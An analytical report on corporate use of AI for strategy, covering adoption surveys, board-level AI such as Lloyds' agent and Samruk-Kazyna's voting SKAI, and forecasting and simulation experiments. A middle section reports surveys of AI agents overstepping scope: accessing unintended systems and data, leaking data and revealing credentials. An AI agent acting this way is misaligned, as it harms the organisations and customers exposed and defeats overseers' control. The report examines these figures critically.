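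Companies that report using AI may use it very little. The ONS found that only 10% of British businesses that use AI described their use as extensive, and the share was 9% among those with 250 or more employees. Larger businesses were also much more likely to be unsure how extensive their use was.

Employees may use AI more than their employers report. In Britain, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported any use. Including education raises the first figure, but Bonney and colleagues also found American workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. An executive may know how many licences the company has bought without knowing how employees use them or which free tools they also use.

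### Strategy is mostly missing from the questions

Among respondents who use AI in their jobs, 50% told McKinsey that it helps them make better decisions, which looks like the McKinsey result most relevant to strategy. They selected this statement from a list, and nobody checked the decisions. The statement covers decisions of any size, so a purchasing manager who picks a better carton supplier could select it, as could a chief executive weighing an acquisition.

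McKinsey's breakdown by function comes closer to measuring the use of agents for strategy. About 5% of respondents reported scaling agents in "strategy and corporate finance", less than half the share in IT. Even that category mixes strategy with corporate finance, which may include a good deal of routine reporting.

Census figures suggest that about 8% of all American firms use AI for strategy and business development. That is 45% of the 18% that use AI at all, compared with 52% for sales and marketing and 41% for IT. Even the 8% may overstate strategic use, because business development can also mean looking for new customers. Small firms also dominate the count. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used generative AI most for writing and editing (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%), so some of the reported strategic use is presumably owners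 editing proposals.

Csaszar and colleagues predicted that companies would delegate first where results are easiest to measure. The McKinsey figures partly fit this prediction. Companies have gone furthest with agents in IT and software engineering, where it is easy to check whether a program runs. Knowledge management also ranks near the top, though its results are harder to measure, and manufacturing comes last, though factories measure their output closely. Ease of measurement is evidently not the only factor. Agents that work through software have less to offer where the work is physical, and a mistake on a production line can be expensive.

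Improving operations is also the main use of AI in the official British data, reported by close to 60% of businesses that use AI. Far fewer use it to develop new products or explore new markets, and those uses are more common at small businesses than at large ones. The standard survey questions suit this subject badly. Ireland's CSO, for example, puts "automating workflows or assisting in decision making" into a single category, which 6.2% of enterprises ticked, so the figure doesn't separate agents that act from chatbots that advise.

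A European Commission poll on AI and "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers with scheduling, performance and staffing, for example), published in October 2026, did measure advice and delegation separately. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 61% of companies said AI helped them make decisions, but respondents described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. The poll covered small and medium-sized businesses and somewhat larger "mid-caps", so its results can't be applied to multinationals. They do suggest that the gap between advice and delegation may be wide, even for fairly routine decisions. Surveys of directors and strategy teams cover strategic use more directly.

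### Returns so far, and the returns executives expect

Companies are using more agents, but the share of managers who say AI has added to profit has not yet grown. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents attributed some part of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called the value significant. But 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

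People may spend the time they save on work that doesn't raise profit, the cost of AI may cancel the gain, or people may overestimate how much time they save. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The profit figure is also a judgement, because nobody can observe what the same company would have earned without AI.

Tinkoff and colleagues draw lessons from the 6%, whom they call high performers. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesigning workflows may be good advice, but the group has 92 people, and each respondent reported both the redesign and the profit. A well-run company might redesign its workflows and make a profit without one causing the other. An executive who had championed an expensive redesign would also have a reason to believe it was profitable.

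Chief executives are much more hopeful. BCG's AI Radar, published in January 2026, surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Companies planned to double their spending on AI to about 1.7% of revenue, and chief executives had committed more than 30% of their AI investment to agents. About 90% believed that agents would produce measurable returns within the year. Measurable returns can be small, though, and only 52% of American chief executives and 44% of British ones were confident that AI would pay off.

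These are beliefs and plans, held by people with a stake in the outcome. In the same survey, 72% of chief executives said they were their company's main decision maker on AI, and half believed their job depended on getting it right. BCG also has a stake, because it sells the kind of help it recommends.

McKinsey's figures on jobs give some idea of how accurate such expectations are. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who took part in both years showed the same pattern, so the gap doesn't come from a change in who answered. Forecasting job cuts differs from forecasting returns, but similar people make both forecasts. The share expecting a smaller workforce in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

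### Rules for agents

Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a January 2026 report. Of these, 74% expected their company to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, and 21% thought their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte describes a mature model as having features such as clear limits on which decisions an agent may take alone, monitoring that flags odd behaviour as it happens, and a record of everything the agent did.

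All of Deloitte's respondents were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme, so they may have rated their own controls generously, which would make 21% too high. The figure could also be too low, because a company could have sensible limits on payments without its respondents calling its controls "mature". Deloitte also has a commercial interest in a low figure, because it advises companies on governance.

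### Have 80% of companies seen agents overstep?

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) has the most alarming survey figure: it claims that 80% of companies have had agents take unintended actions. SailPoint sells identity security software, which controls which people and programs can access which systems. It commissioned the research firm Dimensional Research to survey 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

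The survey asked respondents which kinds of action their company's agents had taken "beyond its intended scope", and they could tick several answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accessed unintended systems | 39% |
| Accessed inappropriate data | 33% |
| Allowed someone to download inappropriate data | 32% |
| Shared inappropriate data | 31% |
| Used the internet | 26% |
| Revealed access credentials | 23% |
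| Ordered something | 16% |
| Other | 4% |
| Never performed an unintended action | 20% |

SailPoint calculated that 80% of respondents had agents that overstepped by subtracting the 20% who ticked "never". The question asked what the agents had done, rather than whether they had overstepped at all. It did not offer "I don't know" as an answer, although several other questions in the survey did. Looking something up online and handing over a password both counted towards the 80%.

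This criticism only partly weakens the figure. At most 30% of respondents can have ticked only internet use, "other" or both, so at least 50% reported something more serious, such as an agent getting into a system it wasn't meant to use. If they answered accurately, overstepping by agents was already common at large companies in 2025.

The survey can't show how often agents overstep, because it set no time period and included no questions about frequency or the damage that followed. A company whose agent once opened the wrong folder counts the same as one whose agent leaks customer records every week. The 80% figure therefore doesn't help determine whether human review of an agent's payments is worth its cost.

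SailPoint's summary overstates the result. One of its key findings is that 80% of companies had agents "accessing and sharing inappropriate data", but the figures for those two answers were 33% and 31%. The report also describes agents being "coaxed" into revealing credentials, but the answer that 23% of respondents ticked did not mention coaxing. Its conclusion recommends specialised identity security for agents, which SailPoint sells.

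The BBC's *How to stop AI agents going rogue* handled the number more carefully. It reported that only 20% of respondents said their agents had never performed an unintended action, and it listed unexpected internet use as one type of unintended action. It described SailPoint as a security company and the respondents as IT professionals, but didn't mention that they all worked on security. Security workers are well placed to notice an incident, and they may also have a stricter idea of what an agent was supposed to do than the department that uses it.

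Later surveys have produced lower but still high figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Exceeding permissions is a clearer test than acting beyond an "intended scope", and the incident figure at least covers a stated period. But Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the work, so the same commercial interest applies.

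All these answers depend on companies knowing what their agents did. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions*, this time for the access-management company Aembit, found that over two-thirds of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Such a company could leave an agent's errors out of its count, or blame an agent for something an employee did. Only 52% of SailPoint's respondents said their company could track and audit all the data an agent accessed, so many of the rest were reporting on unintended actions without a full record to check.

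## Case reports from boardrooms, planning teams and operations

Surveys rarely show what an individual company lets its AI do, but reports on single organisations give some of that detail. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market, to acknowledge that an AI agent supports its board.

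### Lloyds and the board's agenda

Directors and executives at Lloyds use an AI agent to plan agendas, analyse papers before meetings and check their reasoning for bias. Quinn reports in *Lloyds Trials AI "Boardroom Bot" in FTSE First* that the agent can read confidential material under strict access controls but has no vote. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was trialling such tools to get faster analysis and a wider range of views.

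On the ladder of delegation this is an analyst's job, since the directors read the analysis and then decide. But planning the agenda gives the agent more influence than that suggests. If a board has time for five topics and the agent doesn't suggest a failing subsidiary as one of them, the directors may never discuss it, and the minutes wouldn't show the omission.

Lloyds credits generative AI with £50 million of "value" in 2025 and wants £100 million in 2026. Those figures cover the whole bank, so they can't show whether the boardroom agent has improved any decision.

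The agent comes from Board Intelligence, a company that sells software and advice to boards. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects later versions to speak up during meetings when directors seem to be falling into a trap. But she told Retail Banker International that giving AI a formal vote would be a "dangerous leap". Her warning carries some weight because she would presumably gain from selling boards a more powerful product.

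### A vote for SKAI

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, had already given an AI system a vote on its board. The fund controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, rail, energy and telecoms companies. Kazakhstan's president put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026 (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*). In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund introduced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a digital independent board member with voting rights, and said this would make its governance more transparent.

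SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, and the fund has loaded it with all board documents since 2008. The office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, who chairs the board, described SKAI's first meeting in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic manufacturers had grown by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge for the first nine months. The published comparison also lists 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024 and 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025. The 2024 figures are odd because they show fewer contracts than producers, so either somebody mistyped a number or SKAI presented one that needed checking.

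The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the annual report for 2025, SKAI joined the board on 26 September and took part in six of the seven meetings that followed. The attendance table does not record votes, so it doesn't show whether SKAI ever disagreed with anyone.

Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law. In a law firm's analysis, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025) explains the likely problem. The country's company law allows only a "natural person" (a human being) to be a director. The fund pointed to its own statute, under which the government, its sole shareholder, elects the board. Ospanov replies that this rule doesn't change who is eligible.

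SKAI also relies on people to upload the papers, set up its part in a meeting and sign its ballot when the board votes by absentee ballot, but the law forbids directors to pass their duties to others. The board held only five of its 21 meetings in person in 2025, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been an absentee meeting. Whoever chooses what SKAI reads has some of the power that formally belongs to SKAI. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to consider asking for written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part.

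The fund's description of SKAI has become more modest over time. It first told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but its annual report lists SKAI as a member, alongside four human independent directors. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The fund may have changed its wording without reducing SKAI's powers.

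SKAI's board approves large borrowings and acquisitions, so SKAI formally works at the chief-executive tier. But the board also has six human members, according to the listing document, so under simple majority voting SKAI would decide the outcome only if they split evenly. Its known contribution is reporting procurement figures, which is an analyst's work.

In November 2026, investigators detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and the fund got a new one on 1 December. The SKAI pilot thus lost the executive who had publicly vouched for it. The detention is not evidence for or against SKAI, since the suspected offence may concern matters that never reached the board.

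International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, chose a less contentious arrangement and made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer, so no one has to sign a ballot on its behalf. Ospanov describes the system as following live discussions and offering analysis and proposals.

### Arguing against every acquisition

Some directors use AI to raise objections. Birchall heard two examples from the head of Diligent, which sells software for running board meetings. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake to press for changes. At another company, which makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. This spares directors the awkwardness of attacking a colleague's plan.

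When an AI objects to every deal, the board can learn only from its particular arguments, whereas opposition from a director who usually approves deals is itself a warning. If the AI notices that the target company gets half its revenue from one customer, the exercise has been worthwhile. The risk is that after twenty such lists of objections the directors stop reading them closely. The work delegated to the AI is close to an associate's, since it builds a case within a frame that a person has set.

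These examples are probably unusual. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that AI mostly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes. She added that some boards have reportedly used it to break a stalemate. Directors who follow its answer in such a case are in effect giving the deciding vote to an AI that no one appointed.

In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should remain with humans. Those reviews could lead to more delegation or less, and the figure doesn't show how many boards have reached a conclusion. Board Intelligence also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a product to boards considering this question.

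### Which strategy tasks are exposed

BCG's *The Corporate Strategy Function in an AI-First World* (Pidun, Gjerstad and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 80% of the tasks strategists commonly do have high or medium exposure to AI, meaning that AI could automate them or help people with them. The typical strategy team in BCG's database has 11 full-time employees.

To get this figure, Pidun and colleagues started with O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and a set of AI exposure ratings for 41 general work activities. They matched these activities to the tasks that strategy leaders had listed in earlier BCG surveys and found that strategy teams engage in 15 of the 41.

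| Exposure | Activities |
|---|---|
| High | Getting, processing and analysing information; making decisions and solving problems; working with computers |
| Medium | Developing objectives and strategies; organising and planning; communicating and coordinating |
| Low | Developing the organisation; getting business units to work together; integrating a company after a merger |

More than 80% of 15 activities means at least 13, but an activity counts the same whether it takes an hour a month or most of the week. The categories are also broad. "Making decisions and solving problems" covers both a clerk settling a disputed invoice and a team weighing a merger, so its high rating is weak evidence about mergers. The ranking puts developing strategy below analysing information, which seems right.

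In a BCG survey, strategy leaders reported a consistent positive effect from AI only in market intelligence and research. They had seen no material improvement in acquisitions, partnerships or managing the company's portfolio of businesses, though they expected benefits in all their activities within two years.

The companies that Pidun and colleagues name mostly use AI as an analyst. L'Oréal's TrendSpotter scans more than 3,500 online sources to predict beauty trends 6 to 18 months before they become mainstream. BCG credits it with much earlier product launches, but does not say how many of its predictions failed. At the drug company Sanofi, more than 15,000 employees can run strategic analyses and what-if scenarios with a tool called plai. Sanofi's case may matter more for delegation, because the company is moving decisions closer to the front line. Head office can question a central team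 of 11 about its assumptions much more easily than it can question 15,000 people.

Pidun and colleagues would let software handle small adjustments to prices, stock and production, but keep people in charge of the decisions that determine competitive advantage. That boundary is hard to maintain if many small price changes add up to a new competitive position.

### Scenario planning with simulated parties

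Fortune's *Strategizing with AI*, a column mostly by BCG staff, proposes a more ambitious use, in which language models play the competitors or regulators in a company's war games. Companies have long held war games in which managers play these roles and react to one another's moves. Older simulations also had many interacting parties, but a programmer had to write rules for each one's behaviour in advance.

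Suppose a carton manufacturer wants to know whether to build a second factory. The exercise would run roughly as follows:

1. The planning team states the question and takes the market facts and the rules of interaction from a framework it already uses.
2. It sets up the parties, such as a rival manufacturer, a large customer and an environmental regulator, and gives each its own aims and habits. Using several models reduces the influence of any one prompt's biases.
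3. The manufacturer announces the factory, and the parties respond in turn. The rival might cut prices, after which the customer asks for a longer contract.
4. The team runs the simulation many times, since the rival may cut prices in one run and sue in the next.
5. The team looks for moves that work in many different runs, and for plausible events that nobody had considered.
6. Managers take both lists to an ordinary planning meeting and make the decision.

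The AI works as an associate here, proposing options for people to judge. The column rightly warns that an outcome's frequency in the simulation need not match its real probability. If the rival cuts prices in 70 of 100 runs, the chance of a price cut is not necessarily 70%. Because the runs share the same models and description of the market, adding more of them smooths out chance differences but doesn't correct a shared error, such as a false assumption that rivals always defend their market share.

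The column supports the method with a comparison at a large life insurer. The simulation made three of the same recommendations as workshops with the company's leaders and added two new options, one of which was more staff training in emotional intelligence and AI literacy.

The agreement made the insurer's leaders more confident, but it only weakly supports that confidence. The column doesn't give the total number of workshop recommendations, so three could be nearly all of them or a small share. Models and consultants also draw on much the same business literature, so both could repeat a popular mistake. Advice to train staff in AI literacy would suit almost any company in 2025. A stronger test would record the simulation's predictions about competitors and customers, then compare them with what competitors and customers did.

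The method is probably most useful for finding possibilities that managers have missed. The simulation doesn't need to be accurate on average for this, because even one good unexpected idea is valuable and people can discard the poor ones.

### Operations in banking, oil and the post

Lloyds has also built a platform called Envoy on which its teams can create agents. Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils Envoy* describes agents that remember details of a customer's enquiry, so that the customer needn't repeat them later. The agents must follow rules on privacy and on how long they keep information. Teams can publish an agent to an internal marketplace for others to reuse, which saves work, but a flaw in a popular agent would spread to every team that adopts it. Answering customers under fixed rules is routine execution, so it is low on the ladder of delegation even when few people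 supervise it.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, a chapter of its sustainability report for 2025, the fund Samruk-Kazyna says it has more than 35 AI agents in operation. The chapter gives no spending limits or approval steps, so the entries on approval below are inferences from its wording.

| Deployment | Objective | What the AI does | Approval | Reported result | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
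| Head-office agents | Improve processes in procurement, finance, legal support and other functions | Carries out tasks and analyses data within a set process | Probably by staff, since the agents "support" decisions | More than 35 agents in operation | Mostly analyst |
| ABAI, an oil production system | Produce more oil | Helps prepare decisions on pumping water into a reservoir to push out oil | Probably by engineers | 12,000 extra tonnes of oil; preparation cut from 40 hours to 2 | Associate |
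| Postal registration | Process parcels faster | Identifies and registers items by camera | Probably none for each item | Processing 40% faster; sorting errors down to 0.5% | Routine execution |

The oil result is the most informative, because preparation time is easy to measure and both the before and after figures are given. The financial claims need more caution. The fund values ABAI's effect in 2025 at 1.5 billion tenge, roughly $3 million, and projects an effect of 326 billion tenge by 2030, more than 200 times as much. Its list of projects puts results and forecasts under one heading, "Effect from delivery", so readers could easily mistake a forecast for a result.

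The procurement agents would be the closest match to the carton buyer, but the chapter does not specify whether they send orders or only draft them. The fund defines an agent as a digital assistant that "independently executes tasks", analyses data and supports decisions within specified processes. This definition would cover both software that fills in a form and software that pays a supplier.

From 2026, the fund is extending its agents to the companies it owns. Within two years, it wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. That target is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a manager could attach AI summaries to decisions already made, raising the percentage without improving any decision.

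### Companies that hold agents back

Other companies are restricting which systems their agents can reach and deciding when a person must step in, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The article cites a study of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

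The study's percentages don't distinguish between companies that were cautious from the start and companies that granted a permission, then withdrew it after seeing the consequences. A withdrawal would be far more informative, because it would show which permission caused trouble and how much harm it did. The closest example among the organisations described here is SKAI's change from independent director to pilot member, which followed a legal dispute rather than a known error by the system.

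Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one agent with full access, which limits the damage from a wrong decision. A purchasing department could let one agent compare quotes and another draft orders, and give neither the company card. Business Standard also quotes the head of the software company QBurst, who thinks most enterprises should use cheaper, less capable models for now. But a weaker model may make more mistakes in the same job, so narrowing permissions seems more reliable.

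### Who tells these stories

A company has more reason to announce an agent's success than its failure, which might worry customers and embarrass the executive who approved the agent. Suppose 100 companies try agents in purchasing and 20 benefit. If 15 of those 20 publish their results and only 2 of the other 80 do, a reader will find 17 cases, 88% of them successes, even though only 20% of the companies benefited. Collecting more published cases would not correct this bias.

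Suppliers add to the bias because they choose which customers to write about. Microsoft describes how Lloyds adopted its software across the whole bank to "power its agentic future". The stories about AI opposing acquisitions come from a seller of board software, and the one about the life insurer comes from consultants who disclose that some companies they mention are past or present clients. BCG counted more new AI tools for strategy in the first half of 2025 than in the previous two years combined, which means many vendors now need success stories.

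Headlines can exaggerate too. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) gives a striking number for the bank's plans, but readers can't tell from a count of models what any of them is allowed to decide.

Case reports are still good evidence that something has happened at least once. Samruk-Kazyna did put an AI system on its board, although Fergana News asked at the time whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. Details that make a story less impressive also deserve more trust than the rest of it. Lloyds had no promotional reason to call its boardroom agent a trial. The words "on a pilot basis" come from a document for investors, whereas the fund's press release emphasised the vote.

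Lloyds is also taking part in research that could produce better evidence. University of Glasgow's *UofG and Lloyds Banking Group announce groundbreaking agentic AI research programme* describes a four-year plan to test coding agents experimentally in the bank's software teams. The partners announced the work in March 2026, before anyone knew the results, so a disappointing result will be harder to leave unpublished.

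## Experiments on whether AI makes good strategic judgements

Companies choose which of their AI stories to publish, whereas researchers can ask an AI system a strategic question before anyone knows the answer and report the result either way. It is hard to find questions that get a clear answer soon enough, so early studies mostly used expert opinion instead. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write a version of each. The AI versions attracted at least as much interest from investors as the originals. In a second study, the model's ratings of start-up plans correlated at about 0.5 with those of experienced investors. But investors are often wrong about start-ups, and a model could agree with them by making the same mistakes.

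### Thirty ventures with no known outcome

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, aimed to measure strategic foresight, the ability to judge uncertain business outcomes correctly before they happen. They picked 30 American technology projects that were raising funds on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, and asked which would raise the most. They scored the predictions against the money raised rather than against opinions. All 30 projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the results in training. The researchers also put every prediction in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

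For the AI models, the contest worked like this:

1. GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far.
2. Each of the 19 competing models read two summaries, wrote a comparison of about 300 words and named the project it expected to raise more.
3. The model repeated this for every pair of projects in both orders, in case the order affected its choice. Thirty projects make 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons.
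4. The researchers ranked the projects by how many of their 58 comparisons each had won.

They also recruited 346 American managers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined all the choices into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training also ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without access to AI.

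### What a rank correlation measures

The main score in the contest is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if a forecaster does no better than shuffling the list. To calculate it, take the difference *d* between each project's predicted and true rank, square the differences and add them up. For *n* projects:

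ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each rank five projects.

| Project | Money raised | True rank | Ana's rank | Ben's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $480,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | $75,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | $13,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | $700 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | $20 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Ana's squared differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so her correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. She put 8 of the 10 possible pairs in the right order. Ben's squared differences add up to 20, so his correlation is 0, and he got only 4 pairs right. But if each could back only one project, Ben would pick the one that raised $480,000 and Ana the one that raised $13,000.

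### How far ahead the best model was

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money in the forecaster's own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

Csaszar and colleagues put the best investor's accuracy at roughly 60% in parts of their paper but at 67% in their detailed results. The lower figure makes the gap look wider.

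Gemini's lead over the managers is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because with only 30 projects, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 times in 100, just above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and a company has to choose a model without knowing which will do best. The 19 models averaged about 0.51, only a little above the best investor, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the models despite high scores on common tests.

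A second round used 26 new projects and no human forecasters. Correlations were slightly lower than in the first round, and the two rankings of the models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.54). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models remained among the strongest, so a company that had picked one of them after the first round would probably have been satisfied.

The managers' score of 0.19 comes from a combined ranking, so it doesn't show how well a typical manager would do. Each manager saw only six of the 30 projects, and the ranking rests on little more than one judgement per comparison. A model compared every project with every other and wrote about 260,000 words of analysis, while the investors had to sort 30 summaries themselves. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from the amount of analysis it did rather than from better judgement, though that capacity would still be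 worth paying for at a company with 500 proposals to screen.

The last column of the table shows that the managers ranked projects so poorly yet still found most of the money because, like Ben, they made their mistakes lower down the list. But the measure depends heavily on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 78% of the top five's money. A forecaster that put both among its five favourites scored very well, however it ranked the other 28. The managers' 85% is therefore weak evidence of skill, and so are the models' scores.

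Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, which gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. They call this an "augmentation trap" and warn that a person who has the final say can make a good AI forecast worse. The warning seems fair for the first screening of many similar proposals. But a manager who reviews forecasts might overrule one only when the manager has information the model wasn't given, such as news that the founder's main supplier has just gone bankrupt. Managers don't normally average a forecast with a guess. The result also doesn't count against approval steps for payments, which exist to catch rare and expensive errors.

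Kickstarter is an unusually convenient place to test foresight because every project has a similar format, thousands of customers decide the outcome within weeks, and competitors don't cut their prices in response to a model's prediction. But a campaign can raise a lot of money and still fail to deliver the product.

### Eight years at a battery company

Strategic decisions usually build on one another. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested models on a series of such decisions in Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The model runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a newer technology, the supercapacitor. Each year, the model receives sales figures, accounts, customer preferences and market news, and replies with 14 numbers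 that set prices, sales forecasts and research budgets.

Around the fourth year, foreign competition starts to hurt the old battery business. The supercapacitor needs several years of research before many customers want it, but then its sales can grow very fast. A player can do badly by ignoring it or by spending so much on it so early that the old business can no longer fund the research. The game ends early for a player who misses sales forecasts badly or loses money three years in a row.

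Some models' training data evidently included information about the simulation. When the researchers asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four described the game and a way to win it. So the researchers renamed the company EnergyCo, changed the names of its products and markets, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six could then give useful advice on how to win "EnergyCo". The models could still apply general ideas about new technology, which is what the researchers wanted to test.

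Allen and McDonald combined total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the supercapacitor into one score. They compared the scores of 21 commercial and 13 open models with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts.

GPT-3.5 and other early models did much worse than the students. Performance then improved quickly, and several models from early 2025 beat the student average, with OpenAI's small o3-mini in first place. But the later models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all did worse than the students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made healthy profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the supercapacitor, citing long lead times and a poor fit with market demand at the time.

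The newest models in these tests date from late 2025. The project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes the same rise and fall and names no later model. The decline may not have continued in the models companies buy now.

### Was it bad strategy or a different objective?

The standard instruction was to make decisions, but it didn't state the company's goals. Maximising profit could be a reasonable reading of a general manager's job, and GPT-5 did well by that measure. But profit makes up only a third of the combined score. The other two parts both reward growth, and they tended to rise together among the AI players. An owner who wanted dividends might prefer GPT-5's results over the eight years to o3-mini's.

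Allen and McDonald checked this by running the models again with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but still did worse than the best earlier models had done with the original wording. That suggests they weren't weak only because they had misunderstood the goal. But o3-mini and similar models did much worse with the new instructions. They spent so heavily on the supercapacitor that they wrecked the old business and lost the job early. A company that tests models with only one wording could easily choose the wrong model.

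The researchers also removed the rule that ends the game early, in case it alone explained the later models' profit-heavy pattern, but the pattern remained.

A harder problem is that the simulation's designers made the supercapacitor pay off for a player who funds it steadily without underfunding the old business. Many real technologies never pay off, however patiently a company funds them, so the caution that lowered GPT-5's score might save money elsewhere. Researchers would need a set of simulations, including some in which the new technology fails, to tell a bias towards the old business from ordinary prudence.

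The comparison with students is also imprecise, as Allen and McDonald acknowledge. The students were taking a course on this kind of dilemma, which probably helped them. But they played in their own time with no grade at stake, and the researchers cannot rule out that some in the later years used AI. The comparison between models is more reliable because every model played under the same conditions.

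### Why one model can win one test and fail the other

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the Kickstarter contest but scored below the average student on the battery company task. GPT-5 did nearly as well in the contest and also fell short of the average student on the battery task. The tests took place within a few months of each other, so it makes little sense to ask whether these models are good at strategy in general.

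General tests of ability don't reliably show how well a model judges strategy either. In the Kickstarter contest, models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, tended to forecast better. In the battery simulation, higher scores on graduate-level science questions went with better strategy up to early 2025, but with worse strategy after that. Newer models show a similar mismatch on ordinary work. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the organisation's own tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise partly because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

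Part of the explanation is that forecasting an outcome and allocating money are different tasks. Suppose a packaging company thinks a new compostable material has a 30% chance of success. A good forecaster who is asked whether it will succeed should say no, and will be right 7 times out of 10. But if each dollar invested returns $5 if the material succeeds and nothing if it fails, the average return is $1.50 per dollar. If a dollar spent on the existing cartons reliably returns $1.10, the company should probably invest something in the new material.

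The company shouldn't invest everything, because it would lose everything 7 times out of 10. The right amount depends on its cash, how large a loss its owners can bear, and whether a small trial this year would show if a larger investment is worthwhile next year. The forecast doesn't cover any of these. If the company decided not to invest just because failure is likely, it would miss its best opportunity even though the forecast was accurate.

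Strategy also involves deciding which question to ask. The packaging company might spend months comparing two carton materials when its customers would prefer to rent reusable crates. It would not discover this by improving its forecasts about the materials or the way it divides the budget between them. In both experiments, people had already framed the problem. The models had to predict which of two campaigns would raise more, or decide how to split a budget between two technologies.

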